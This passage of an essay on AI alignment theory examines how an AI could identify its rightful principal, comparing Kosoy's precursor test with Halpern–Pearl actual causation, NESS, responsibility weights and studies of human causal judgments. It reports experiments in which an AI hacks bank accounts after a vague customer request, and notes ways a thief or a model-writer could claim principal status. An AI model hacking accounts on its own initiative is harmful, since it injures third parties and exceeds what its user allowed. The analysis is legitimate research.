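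Someone can also count as a precursor because of a policy they had no reason to follow. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) distinguishes what a person ought to do given all the relevant facts from what they ought to do given what they have reason to believe. In the first, objective sense, a utilitarian can hold that Hitler's parents acted wrongly in having a child, although they could not have known it and deserve no blame. The precursor test is also objective, since it doesn't depend on what a person had reason to believe. If only Ada could have built G, then her grandparents are precursors, because they could have followed policies under which she would never have been born. Kosoy recognised that without a further step to find the user, the AI might assist any human who ever lived, and maybe some hominids.

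Philosophers face a similar problem with omissions. Suppose your gardener fails to water your flowers while you are away, and they die. They would have lived if he had watered them, but also if the Queen had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses. One requires a cause to depart from what is normal, so only the gardener's omission counts, because watering was his job. The other accepts both omissions as causes and explains why we rarely have reason to mention the Queen's.

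Neither response helps G much. To use the first, G would have to know whose job it was to decide whether G should run, and Kosoy hoped to keep such human norms out of the definition. The second leaves the Queen on the list. Choosing a principal requires some way to select among an event's many causes, but Lewis deliberately offered no account of how we pick out "the" cause, because he wanted a theory of what it is to be one of the causes.

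Testing policies therefore produces too many principals instead of too few. If nobody passes, G has no goals to act on. If eight billion people pass and G weights them equally, Ada gets one eight-billionth of the total weight. Kosoy proposed further tests, such as closeness to G, to shorten the list, but the precursor test alone is little better than the but-for test at making G serve Ada in these cases.

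### What counts as the same AI

A backup matters only if it would have started the same AI. Kosoy and Appel identify G with its program, so it makes no difference who starts it, when, or on which machine. Ada cannot qualify in late preemption just because G would have started ten minutes later without her. If Ben's code is identical to hers, the equation is g = a ∨ b and neither start was necessary. If his code would have behaved differently in even one situation, there are two programs with separate equations,

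g₁ = a and g₂ = b.

Ada's program then depends on Ada's start alone, however ready Ben was to run something similar.

Whether two copies count as one program or two can depend on convention. Suppose Ada's and Ben's copies differ only in a configuration file that contains the owner's name. If the file counts as part of the program, Ada's version would not have run without her. If it counts as an input, she and Ben ran the same program, which would have run even if she had not started it. The same question arises when a company runs a language model with different standing instructions for each customer.

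Lewis considered a parallel choice about events in *Postscripts to "Causation"*. He calls an event fragile if a change in when or how it happened would have made it a different event, and he allows that fragility comes in degrees. If a death is fragile enough, every member of a firing squad caused it, because one bullet fewer would have made it a slightly different death. But then a gentle soldier who refused to fire also caused it, because one more bullet would have changed it too. Similarly, if a poisoning victim ate a big dinner that slowed the poison's passage into the blood, the dinner was a cause of the death. Lewis thought a theory would need a strict standard of fragility in some cases and a lenient one in others to get the right answers, and he had no principle for when to switch.

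A strict standard has the same drawback for programs. If an intern corrected one word in G's greeting, that exact program would never have run without the intern. Even more people could have prevented a trained neural network, because leaving one document out of the training data would usually change the final weights a little. Anyone who wrote one of those documents could have prevented that exact network. A more lenient standard excludes the intern and the writers, but it also makes Ben's version more likely to count as G.

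Strictness does not guarantee Ada a place either. Hall describes a variant, which he credits to Steve Yablo, where Billy throws a smart rock. If Suzy's throw had been even slightly off, the smart rock would have broken the bottle in exactly the same way at exactly the same time. Similarly, Ben could write a script that compares Ada's installation with a stored copy and launches the copy on schedule if she is late or has changed anything.

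One could avoid this by defining G as "the program run that Ada started". Nobody else could have started that run, so Ada would pass trivially. Lewis rejects a similar view of events, which he attributes to Peter van Inwagen, partly because it trivializes claims of the form "without the cause, the effect would not have occurred". Somebody would also have to tell G which run was its own, but in Kosoy and Appel's theory no copy has a special place in the world.

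**Copies and restarts.** Suppose Ada runs G on one server and Ben runs an identical copy on another. To count as a precursor, Ada then needs a policy that stops both. With a restart, the result depends on why the later run was possible. Ada starts G on Monday (m = 1), it crashes, and Ben restarts it on Thursday (r = 1). If he could do so only because G had run on Monday, then

g = m ∨ (m ∧ r) = m,

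so Ada's start was necessary and Ben's was not. This holds even if the Thursday run lasts for years and does all the important work. If Ben had his own copy and would have started it on Thursday anyway, g = m ∨ r, and neither start was necessary.

G could instead look for people who could have prevented it from running with its present memories. Ben would then qualify for the Thursday run, but so would everyone whose messages G remembers. G could also influence who writes to it next, so the rule would lose one of its main advantages, that G cannot alter the relation the rule depends on.

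A neural network's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. If Ada is already running G when a thief copies its weights and starts a second copy, the thief's action was not necessary for G to run. The thief may still pass the policy test, because someone with enough access to copy the weights might also have been able to delete them.

The result is worse if Ada trained G but decided not to run it, perhaps because it failed a safety test. Let k = 1 if she trains it and h = 1 if the thief runs it. Then g = k ∧ h, which is the two-key case with the thief in Ben's place. Ada and the thief both pass, even by the but-for test. Retraining the weights before running them would exclude neither the thief nor Ada, whose work the new program would still depend on. Under the precursor rule, a thief who steals G and runs it first becomes a precursor, while one who only impersonates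 Ada gains nothing.

### People who could have prevented G together

Ada can also qualify in the redundant cases if G tests sets of people. A *preventing group* is a set of people who could together have kept G from running by adopting certain policies, where no smaller set within it could have done so. Without the second condition, any bystander would qualify, because they could be added to a group that could have prevented G without them.

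If each person can only act as in the table or refrain, the two-key case has two preventing groups, {Ada} and {Ben}. Overdetermination and both kinds of preemption each have one, {Ada, Ben}. Double prevention has two, {Ada} and {the guard}. Every case now has at least one preventing group. Lewis made a related point about overdetermination in his postscripts. The two redundant causes make up a larger event, and the effect would not have occurred if both had been absent.

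Tomlin (2022), in *Impure Non-Identity Problem*, discusses a moral version in which five people stab Julius Caesar at the same time. One stab is enough to kill him, so he would have died even if any one of them had held back. The only preventing group contains all five. By contrast, if five directors unanimously approve G when a majority would have sufficed, any three could have blocked it. There are ten such groups of three, and each director belongs to six of them, although no single vote was necessary.

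It is less clear how belonging to a group gives each person a claim on G. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) argued that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the harm would have occurred without it. By analogy, Ada could be a principal because she and Ben together could have prevented G. But Parfit withdrew his argument four years later. In his example, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. He now held that the men together acted wrongly in the objective sense, but that neither did so individually.

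The group version therefore needs another rule for moving from the pair to its members. G could try to serve the pair as a single agent, but two people who never coordinated may not share any goal. Parfit also held that groups do not make decisions over and above those of their members. So G would probably have to infer Ada's and Ben's goals separately and then combine them. The fact that they could have prevented G together does not determine how much weight each should get. Parfit could leave the causal puzzle about the gunmen unsolved because he thought blame depends on what each man intended and tried to do. G's rule cannot avoid the puzzle this way because it ignores intentions.

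Parfit's treatment of collusion is more useful here. If the gunmen agreed in advance to shoot, and neither would have acted without the other's agreement, there was no overdetermination when they made the agreement. Suppose Ada and Ben meet on Monday and agree that both will start G on Friday. Let i and j be 1 if Ada and Ben respectively agree, and suppose each will start G only if both do. Then a = b = i ∧ j, so

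g = a ∨ b = i ∧ j.

Either of them could have prevented G by refusing on Monday. A policy covers Monday as well as Friday, so both are precursors even without considering sabotage or applying a group test.

With the full range of policies, however, the group version brings back all the surplus principals. The electrician is a preventing group of one, and Ada and Ben each are too if each could have sabotaged the other. Many larger groups also qualify, such as any set of voters just large enough to have elected a government that would have banned G. Nearly every adult in a democracy might belong to one. G could avoid this by considering only whether people start it or refrain, but somebody would have to specify that those are the choices that matter. Even then, the group in the early preemption case is {Ada, Ben}, and the test doesn't distinguish Ada, who started G, from Ben, who watched her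 do it.

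## Do theories of actual causation pick better principals?

The precursor test identifies who could have prevented G's creation, whether that is one person or a group. Theories of actual causation identify who caused G to exist, so in early preemption they might pick Ada and leave out Ben. If G is meant to serve whoever brought it into existence, actual causation seems a better guide than the ability to prevent G's creation.

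### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the but-for test but apply it with some other facts changed or held fixed. Ada's start can then count as a cause because, if Ben had done nothing, G would not have run without it. The hard part is limiting which facts one may change, because with too much freedom Ben would also count as a cause in late preemption. Halpern and Pearl published a first version in 2001 and a stricter one in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) gives a third, still stricter version.

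All the versions are relative to a model M, made up of variables and structural equations, and to some background facts u. Let C be the variables we are testing, with actual values c and alternative values c′. We divide the model's variables into Z, which contains C and the variables that carry their influence to G, and N, which contains the rest. Let z* be the actual values of Z. The expression (M, u) ⊨ ψ means that ψ is true in the model given u, and [a ← 0] ψ means that ψ would be true if someone set a to 0.

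In the 2005 form, C = c is an actual cause of G's running if there is a choice of Z, N, c′ and new values n′ for N that meets these conditions:

- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (C = c) ∧ (g = 1). The candidate cause happened, and G ran.
- **AC2(a):** (M, u) ⊨ [C ← c′, N ← n′] (g = 0). With N changed to n′, G would not have run if C had been different.
- **AC2(b):** (M, u) ⊨ [C ← c, N₀ ← n′, Z₀ ← z*] (g = 1) for every subset N₀ of N and Z₀ of Z. With C as it actually was, G runs even if we make only some of the changes to N, and even if we force some variables in Z back to their actual values.
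- **AC3:** no smaller part of C meets AC1 and AC2. This stops "Ada started G and sneezed" from counting as a cause.

In the overdetermination case, g = a ∨ b. To test whether Ada's start is a cause, we put b in N and set it to 0. G then runs if and only if Ada starts it, which satisfies AC2(a). If she starts it, G runs whether b is 0 or 1, which satisfies AC2(b). Ada's start is therefore a cause, and so is Ben's, by the same argument.

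The 2015 form keeps AC1 and AC3 but allows us only to hold the variables in N at their actual values, n*:

(M, u) ⊨ [C ← c′, N ← n*] (g = 0).

AC2(b) is no longer needed, because it follows from the other conditions. In overdetermination, we can't assume that Ben stayed away when we test whether Ada's start is a cause. As long as b = 1, G runs whatever Ada does, and the same holds with their roles reversed, so neither start is a cause by itself. If we change both, G doesn't run, so the cause is the joint event a = 1 ∧ b = 1. Halpern calls each start *part* of a cause and notes that what we ordinarily think of as causes are often parts of causes in this sense.

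In late preemption, the results depend on which variables the model includes. If it contains only a, b and g, the equation is g = a ∨ b and the results are the same as in overdetermination. *Causes and Explanations* concludes more generally that we can distinguish the real cause from the backup only if the model includes a variable whose value depends on which of them took effect. Here, those variables are x and y, which represent whether Ada's and Ben's installations finish.

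Under the 2015 form, we hold y at 0, because Ben's installation never finished, and set a to 0. Ada's installation doesn't finish either, so G doesn't run, and Ada's start is a cause. If we set b to 0 instead, Ada's installation still finishes, and G runs whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. Ben's start is therefore not part of a cause. The 2005 form gives the same answer. Ada's start passes if we set b to 0. Ben's start passes AC2(a) if we set a to 0 but fails AC2(b), because when we return y to its actual value of 0, neither installation finishes and G doesn't run.

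Early preemption works similarly. Ben in fact did nothing, so we hold b at 0, and G then depends on Ada. When we hold nothing fixed, a cause in the 2015 sense is much like a preventing group, and it includes both Ada and Ben. Holding Ben's inaction fixed leaves only Ada, a distinction the group test missed.

The revisions also removed people whose contributions came to nothing. Suppose Ada gives Ben an installer that he never uses, and their colleague Edith starts G by herself:

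g = (a ∧ b) ∨ e, with a = 1, b = 0 and e = 1.

Under the 2001 version, Ada's gift was a cause of G, because the gift would have made a difference if Ben had used the installer and Edith had stayed at home. AC2(b) in the 2005 version rules this out, because if Edith had stayed at home and Ben had acted as he actually did, G wouldn't have run even with Ada's gift.

The 2005 form still counts too many people as causes. In an example that Halpern takes from Jonathan Livengood, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and A's 17 supporters are the causes of the victory. If a candidate C is added and gets no votes, B's two supporters become causes too, because if eight of A's supporters had switched to C, one more vote for C would have produced a tie. If a company chose G over a rival program in this way, G would have to serve the two people who voted for the rival, but only because a third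 program was on the ballot. The 2015 form excludes them. Halpern also proved that every part of a cause under the 2015 form is a cause under the 2005 form, so replacing the older definition can remove names from G's list but cannot add any.

### Sufficient sets, production and simplified models

Lawyers have another way to deal with redundant causes, Richard Wright's NESS test. It defines a cause as a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, meaning a set of conditions that actually held and was enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without that element. In overdetermination, Ada's start is sufficient alone, and so is Ben's, so both are causes. In the two-key case, both are causes because only the pair is sufficient and each is necessary to it.

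On a simple reading, Ben also passes the test in late preemption, since his start was enough to guarantee that G would run one way or another. To exclude him, we have to require sufficiency at every step. Ben's installation never finished, so only Ada's start is connected to G by an unbroken series of steps. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) builds a definition from Wright's idea and gives conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition. All of Halpern and Pearl's examples meet those conditions, including their example of late preemption.

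Ned Hall's distinction between dependence and production divides the cases differently. Dependence is the but-for test, while production requires a connected process that leads to the effect. Ada and Ben both produce G in overdetermination, but only Ada does in the preemption cases. In double prevention, the guard who stopped the saboteur does not produce G. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), in 2018 Beckers and Vennekens redefined actual causation using these two relations.

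Under a rule based on production, G would not have to serve guards, police officers or anyone else who merely kept the way clear. But whether Ada is the principal would depend on how her switch is wired, which is an irrelevant detail. Suppose the switch works by releasing a latch that was holding back the start-up process. Pressing the switch then removes an obstacle, as the guard did, so Ada doesn't produce G and isn't its principal.

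A more recent theory comes from Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*. It counts an event as a cause if the outcome depends on it in a suitably simplified model. The simplification removes a connection between two variables and leaves open what that connection used to settle. In late preemption, we can remove the connection from Ben's installation to G. The equation then becomes

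g = 1 if x = 1; otherwise g may be 0 or 1.

If Ada had not started G, it might not have run, so she is a cause. The rules for simplifying do not allow a similar argument for Ben. Removing a connection must also end one variable's influence on another, and must not eliminate any existing dependence. In overdetermination, ignoring either start makes G depend on the other, so the theory appears to count both as causes.

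Beckers justifies this by arguing that a causal model is often just the simplest one that fits the data, and that a looser model might turn out to be correct. He does not rely on intuitions about examples. His argument applies well to G, since G will never be certain of its account of its origin.

| Theory | Two keys | Overdetermination | Early preemption | Late preemption | Double prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
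| Dependence (but-for) | Ada and Ben | nobody | nobody | nobody | Ada and the guard |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2005 | Ada and Ben | Ada and Ben, separately | Ada | Ada | Ada and the guard |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 | Ada and Ben | Ada and Ben, jointly | Ada | Ada | Ada and the guard |
| NESS, step by step | Ada and Ben | Ada and Ben | Ada | Ada | Ada and the guard |
| Production | Ada and Ben | Ada and Ben | Ada | Ada | Ada |
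| Beckers | Ada and Ben | Ada and Ben | Ada | Ada | Ada and the guard |

Every theory except simple dependence does better than the precursor test on these cases. None leaves G without a principal, and none makes it serve Ben for watching or the saboteur for trying to stop it. The remaining disagreement about overdetermination matters little if G serves everyone who is part of a cause. But the table assumes that somebody has already written down the right variables.

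### Responsibility as a weight

When there are several causes, G has to decide how much each of them counts. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility that might help. It is 0 for anything that is not a cause, and otherwise

1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on the candidate. In overdetermination, G depends on Ada once we change Ben's start, so k = 1 and her degree is 1/2. Ben's is also 1/2. In the two-key case k = 0 and each has a degree of 1.

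When votes count equally, the degree of responsibility of each voter on the winning side falls as the margin grows. Suppose eleven directors vote 11–0 to run G. One director's vote becomes decisive only after five others have changed theirs, so each director has a degree of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six in the majority is decisive and has a degree of 1, while the five opponents have 0. In a 1001–0 vote, each person's degree is 1/501. The measure also works when some people control more votes than others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter is decisive and has a degree of 1. Another has a degree of 1/2 because he becomes decisive only if the first splits his eight votes evenly.

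These degrees add up to 11/6 for the unanimous vote and 6 for the close one, rather than 1. If G used them directly, a hypothesis in which six people were each essential would have six times the influence of an equally likely hypothesis in which Ada acted alone. G would therefore have to divide each person's degree by the total within each hypothesis. Every director would then get 1/11 after the unanimous vote and every supporter would get 1/6 after the close one, the same as if G had divided responsibility equally among the causes. Similarly, Ada and Ben would get half each whether there were two keys or two redundant starts.

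The measure makes a difference only when people had unequal roles. Suppose G needs Ada's approval and that of either Ben or Edith, and all three approve:

g = a ∧ (b ∨ e).

Ada's degree is 1, and Ben and Edith have 1/2 each. Dividing each degree by their total gives shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which seems fair. But someone who plans ahead can exploit the rule. If Ben brings ten friends and all twelve people start G at once, everyone has a degree of 1/12, and Ada's share falls from 1/2 to 1/12.

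Late preemption raises a different difficulty, because Ada's degree depends on what we may suppose. In the model with x and y, Ben's degree is 0, but Ada's can be 1 or 1/2. It is 1 if we may suppose that she stayed away and Ben's installation still failed to finish. Chockler and Halpern point out that this kind of supposition can be unreasonable, since in the story the backup would have worked. If we rule it out, we have to remove Ben's start as well, and Ada's degree falls to 1/2. The choice doesn't affect G within a single hypothesis, because Ada has the only positive degree and gets the whole share either way.

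Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of *blame*, which is the degree of responsibility that an agent should expect its action to have, given what it believed beforehand. In a firing squad of ten where one unknown rifle is loaded, the marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10 if they all think every rifle equally likely to be the loaded one. G could average over its own uncertainty in the same way. If it gives a weight of 0.9 to a hypothesis in which Ada started it alone and 0.1 to one in which she and Ben started it together, Ada's overall share is

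0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95.

None of these numbers reflect what people intended, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions out. They said that moral questions need more than their definitions provide. If Ada decides to run G and an intern presses the switch on her instructions, G depends on each of them, so both have a degree of 1.

### Who chooses the variables?

In late preemption, adding x and y gave Ada sole credit. The same technique also works when the two starts are symmetrical. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match start together, and the table applies his argument to Ada and Ben. In every row, both start G at the same moment, and the equations make G run if at least one of them starts it.

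| Added variables | Equation for g | Causes under the 2015 form |
|---|---|---|
| none | a ∨ b | the two starts jointly |
| m₁ = ¬a ∧ b ("only Ben started it") | a ∨ m₁ | Ada's start |
| m₂ = a ∧ ¬b ("only Ada started it") | b ∨ m₂ | Ben's start |
| m₁, m₂ and m₃ = a ∧ b ("both started it") | m₁ ∨ m₂ ∨ m₃ | each start separately |

In the second row, if we hold m₁ at its actual value of 0 and remove Ada's start, G doesn't run. Nothing comparable works for Ben. Halpern considers this dependence on the choice of variables an advantage, because the variables in a model express what we care about. If we care whether the fire came about through lightning, we include a variable for that, and the answer changes. This is reasonable for an investigator who has a question in mind. But G is trying to find out whose concerns matter, so it can't use those concerns to choose its variables. Whoever writes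 the model could make themselves the principal without changing any fact about who did what.

Someone might object that the asymmetry in late preemption is real and that x and y only record it. *Causes and Explanations* answers the complaint that such variables build in the answer with a model that labels events by time instead. The model records when each person threw a rock and when the bottle was hit, but not whose rock hit it, and the first thrower still comes out as the cause. So G could perhaps get the right answer in late preemption from a detailed enough physical history. But this doesn't help with Ben's role in moving things around. Suppose Ada's installation was heading for the left-hand server, Ben redirected it to the right-hand one, and it would have worked equally well on either. With one variable for which server the installation used, Ben is not a cause of G. With separate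 variables for "used the left server" and "used the right server", he is a cause under every version of the definition, because if we hold "used the left server" at 0 and undo his redirection, the installation reaches neither server. Halpern discusses the same structure with a train and two tracks that rejoin.

The range of values a variable can take also matters. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 form, only the first company is a cause. Under the 2005 form, the second is also a cause if the first could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, but not if the first could only have dumped 0 or 100. If Ada and Ben had donated computing time in these amounts, Ben's claim on G under the 2005 form would depend on what other amounts Ada's contract allowed her to give.

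G's hypotheses also don't come with structural equations. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) gives a definition of cause that doesn't need them, only a model that gives a meaning to counterfactuals. A is a cause of B if both are true and there is some true statement C such that B would have been false if A had been false and C had still been true. The definition also includes a minimality condition. If C may only list the values of variables, the results match those of the 2015 form.

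The choice of variables then becomes a choice of language, that is, of which statements to allow. Suppose it rained on Friday in the two-key case. The statement "It rained if and only if Ada turned her key" is then true. If it had been dry and that statement had still been true, Ada would not have turned her key and G would not have run. The rain therefore meets Halpern and Pass's second condition unless somebody rules out such statements.

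G would also have trouble supplying the counterfactuals. With structural equations, we can suppose that Ada refrained and Ben did nothing, even when the equation b = ¬a implies that he would have stepped in, because we can override that equation. Kosoy's hard counterfactual can only select among the possibilities that a hypothesis already contains. If G is certain that Ben would have stepped in, there is no possibility in which both do nothing, so G cannot evaluate that counterfactual.

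### Bystanders and the standard of what is normal

The verdicts in the first table look good partly because the electrician is missing from it. Give her a variable, so that p = 1 if she leaves the power on, and suppose Ada and Ben both start G:

g = p ∧ (a ∨ b).

G would not have run if the electrician had cut the power. Halpern proved that every but-for cause counts as a cause in all three versions of the definition, so her doing nothing is a cause of G. Under the 2015 version it is a cause in its own right, while Ada's start is only part of one. The electrician's degree of responsibility is 1, and Ada's and Ben's are 1/2 each, so the electrician gets half of the total weight for leaving a power line alone. Ben becomes a cause again in early preemption once we add a variable for whether he wipes Ada's disk, because his leaving it alone was necessary too. Ada's grandparents are also causes,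 through something they actually did.

One way to exclude these people is to leave variables out of the model. In *Causes and Explanations*, oxygen cannot be a cause of a forest fire if it is part of the model's background. But then we again face the problem of who chooses the variables. The other solution is to add a standard of normality. Halpern's 2008 paper combines causal models with a theory of defaults, meaning assumptions about what normally happens. In a later version by Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, a *witness*, the altered situation that shows something to be a cause, counts only if it is at least as normal as what really happened. Electricians don't normally cut the power to other people's computers, so the electrician is excluded. Ada is still included if not starting a program is at least as normal as starting one.

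No refinement of the equations can make such a standard unnecessary. Hitchcock describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there and he wants to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. Let f = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, q = 1 if there is no poison in the coffee, and l = 1 if the victim lives:

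q = ¬f; l = f ∨ q.

Except for the letters, these equations are the same as those of early preemption, b = ¬a and g = a ∨ b. Any theory that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore treat Ada and the bodyguard alike. Yet most people would say Ada caused G to run and the bodyguard did not save anybody.

Halpern rejects the bodyguard's witness, in which the bodyguard leaves out the antidote and the assassin adds poison anyway, because it contradicts the story. Ada's witness has the same defect, since in it she leaves the switch alone and Ben, who was waiting for her to do that, does nothing. To keep Ada and exclude the bodyguard, the standard must rank Ben's failure to act as more normal than an unprovoked poisoning. That judgment is plausible, but G would need some basis for it.

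G might define "normal" as "usual", which it could learn from data. But if Ada starts a new program every Friday, a Friday without one is less normal than what happened, so the rule rejects her witness and she is no longer a cause of G. The result is worse when a thief runs a program that Ada trained and then shelved. Ada routinely trains programs, so a situation in which she trained nothing is less normal than the real one, and G would no longer count her as a cause. It would still count the thief, because theft is rare and a situation without it is more normal.

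Defining "normal" by people's duties does not solve this. If Ada's job required her to train the program, she fails in her duty in any situation where she doesn't train it. The thief had a duty not to steal, so his witness is acceptable. Both standards favour him because people usually look for causes to explain something surprising or to find out who was at fault, and for both purposes they want to find a departure from the norm, but the rightful principal of an AI will often be someone who did nothing abnormal.

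The designers could give G a different standard, perhaps one that treats inaction as normal for everyone. This would remove the electrician and keep Ada, but it would also keep the thief, the intern and the grandparents. To do better, the designers would have to build ownership, employment and consent into G, and these are the kind of human norms Kosoy hoped to avoid.

### How people divide causality between an AI and its makers

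If G needs human judgments about causes, then how people make those judgments matters. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments in which British and American participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts after a customer's request. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, how well it could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the losses would have been without it.

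In the first experiment, with 50 participants, the customer only asked the AI to generate money, and the AI decided to hack the accounts. The average causality rating was 80.4 for the AI and 42.2 for the customer. The second experiment varied who decided what, with 52 to 56 people in each condition. When the customer ordered the hacking himself, his rating was 82 and the AI's was 62. When the AI chose the goal as well as the method, the ratings were 48 for the customer and 78 for the AI, close to those for the original story.

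These results suggest that if Ada asked an earlier system for a useful assistant, and that system designed and launched G on its own initiative, many people would probably regard the earlier system as the main cause. However, people seem to hold humans to a different standard. The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a man did the hacking. When the AI explicitly ordered him to hack, the man's rating was 84 and the AI's was 56. When it made only a vague request for money, the ratings were 93 and 27. An AI that chose to hack after the same vague request had received about 80.

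The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the customer ordered the hacking, and the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway. In the other, the customer made the vague request and left the AI unsupervised, and the developer had failed to run adequate security tests.

| Average causality rating | Hacking ordered, warning ignored (81 people) | Vague request, tests neglected (78 people) |
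|---|---|---|
| Customer | 85.7 | 38.1 |
| AI | 54.3 | 73.3 |
| Developer | 77.9 | 81.8 |

Participants' ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the two versions, so they treated neglecting the tests much like ignoring their results. They were willing to count an omission as a cause, at least when it broke a professional standard. This fits theories that rely on normality better than theories of production.

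The ratings did not simply follow the but-for test either. In the first version, participants put the chance of losses at 58.8 out of 100 without the customer and 28.7 without the developer. Yet they gave the customer the higher causality rating, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

People's answers also depended on how the story divided the parties. Mentioning the developer reduced the customer's rating for the vague request from 50.9 to 38.1, but left the AI's unchanged. In the fifth experiment, with about 80 people in each condition, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The customer's rating for the same request then fell to 25.0. Ordinary judgments thus have the same weakness as the formal definitions, since describing one party in more detail can change another party's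 share.

All five experiments used a single kind of harm, and none asked participants who had created the AI or whom it should serve. The developer's high ratings may be largely due to negligence. An AI that learned what "cause" means from judgments like these might identify Ada more confidently if she had built it carelessly than if she had built it carefully.

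## What if the creator's choice is already fixed in the AI's model?

Whichever method G uses to identify its creators, it has to suppose that someone acted differently. The precursor test does this by deleting possibilities, which works only if at least one remains. When Kosoy proposed the definition, she pointed out that sometimes none will.

In the four-row example, Ada could either build or refrain. Suppose G then reads her emails and test reports and arrives at a more specific hypothesis that she will certainly build, which eliminates two of the four rows.

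| Ada's output | G's output | Record |
|---|---|---|
| build | 0 | 0 |
| build | 1 | 1 |

To test Ada, G now supposes that she outputs *refrain*, which means deleting both remaining rows. This leaves a set whose only member gives every possibility a weight of zero. Kosoy said it was unclear what to do with such a hypothesis. One of her readers found this puzzling, because if Ada built G, then surely G would not have run if she hadn't. People reason this way by imagining a world that differs from the real one, but a hard counterfactual can't add such a world.

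Neither of the obvious conventions G could adopt for empty hypotheses helps. If a program counts as running unless some remaining possibility lacks it, then G still counts as running and Ada doesn't qualify. If a program counts as running only when some remaining possibility contains it, Ada qualifies, but so does a shepherd whose whole life the hypothesis fixes, because supposing that he whistled a different tune also leaves no possibilities.

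The problem also affects agents other than Ada. Kosoy and Appel proved that, in their original theory, making a hypothesis more specific never removes any of the computations it guarantees. If a hypothesis guarantees that G runs, so does every narrower version of it, including any version in which Ben or the electrician follows some other policy. Such a hypothesis therefore contains no precursors under the first convention.

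Yet a good reasoner should favour hypotheses of this kind. Kosoy and Appel consider it an advantage of their approach that an agent can treat its own existence as evidence for a theory that explains it. A theory that implies G exists usually explains G's existence better than one that leaves it in doubt. So G may get worse at finding its creator as it better understands where it came from.

### Why G's own choices are different

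G also deletes possibilities when it makes its own decisions. To compare outputs 0 and 1, it supposes each in turn, and some possibilities must remain under each supposition. In the discussion of Kosoy and Appel's article, Kosoy said that an agent therefore needs Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour. With ordinary probabilities, she added, supposing most policies would lead to "Nirvana", her name for a contradiction that the theory scores as a perfect outcome because an empty hypothesis has an expected loss of zero.

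Designers can give G the uncertainty it needs. In one of Kosoy and Appel's constructions, a hypothesis starts with total uncertainty about the agent's policy and then describes how the world would respond to each possible policy. This uncertainty is also reasonable for G, because it has not finished deciding.

Ada's decision is in the past and has left evidence, so G has no similar reason to keep it open. The designers could require every hypothesis to leave everyone's choices open, but then G couldn't predict what anyone will do. G judges each plan by its worst case when a hypothesis gives no probabilities, so it would have to plan as though Ada might destroy its server at any moment.

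### Kosoy's three replies

Kosoy suggested changing the definition so that G consults less specific hypotheses as well. She also considered three ways the original definition might work without the change.

The hypotheses that fix Ada's choice may be too complicated to matter. G's prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its description. Physics has no short expression for "Ada presses the switch", so a hypothesis that adds this to the laws of physics must specify where in the universe she is and which movements of matter count as pressing a switch. If that takes 300 bits, the hypothesis starts with 2⁻³⁰⁰ times the weight of an otherwise identical one that leaves her choice open.

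This reply fails when her choice follows from something G has other reasons to believe. Suppose the 300 bits describe Ada's character, and this description implies that she builds G and also correctly predicts 1,000 of her other yes-or-no choices, which G has on record. If a vaguer hypothesis gives each of those choices a probability of ½, the records favour the detailed hypothesis by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. After the penalty of 2³⁰⁰ for its extra bits, it is still favoured by a factor of 2⁷⁰⁰. Deterministic laws with a simple starting state would fix her choice without any extra bits. The reply therefore works best for a G that knows little about Ada.

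Kosoy's next point concerns hypotheses that leave Ada's choice open and attach no probabilities to it, as the original four rows did. G can detect Ada under such a hypothesis, but the hypothesis then has little influence on what G does. Suppose the result is worth 10 to Ada if G runs and outputs 1, 6 if it runs and outputs 0, and 2 if it never runs. The worst cases for the two plans are

min(10, 2) = 2 and min(6, 2) = 2.

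Both plans get the same score, so the hypothesis gives G no reason to prefer the one Ada would like better. Kosoy calls such a hypothesis "effectively falsified", although no evidence counts against it.

The score has an upper limit but no lower limit. A plan worth −5 to Ada would still score −5, so the hypothesis would steer G away from plans that are worse for her than G's absence. For a selfish agent, even this influence disappears, because in Kosoy and Appel's original theory a selfish agent must treat its own death as the worst outcome. Kosoy's observation therefore makes the difficulty worse, because G can't detect Ada under hypotheses that fix her choice and has little reason to help her under those that leave it wholly uncertain.

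Probabilities offer a partial way out. If a hypothesis gives Ada a 0.9 chance of building G, the two plans score

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 and 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6,

so G can tell them apart. Supposing that she refrains also leaves something, namely a tenth of the original probability. A hard counterfactual treats the missing nine-tenths as a contradiction, but G could scale the remaining tenth back up to 1. That is ordinary conditional probability, and it shows what G should believe on learning that Ada did refrain. This can differ from what would have happened if she had.

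### Creation that depends on what the AI will do

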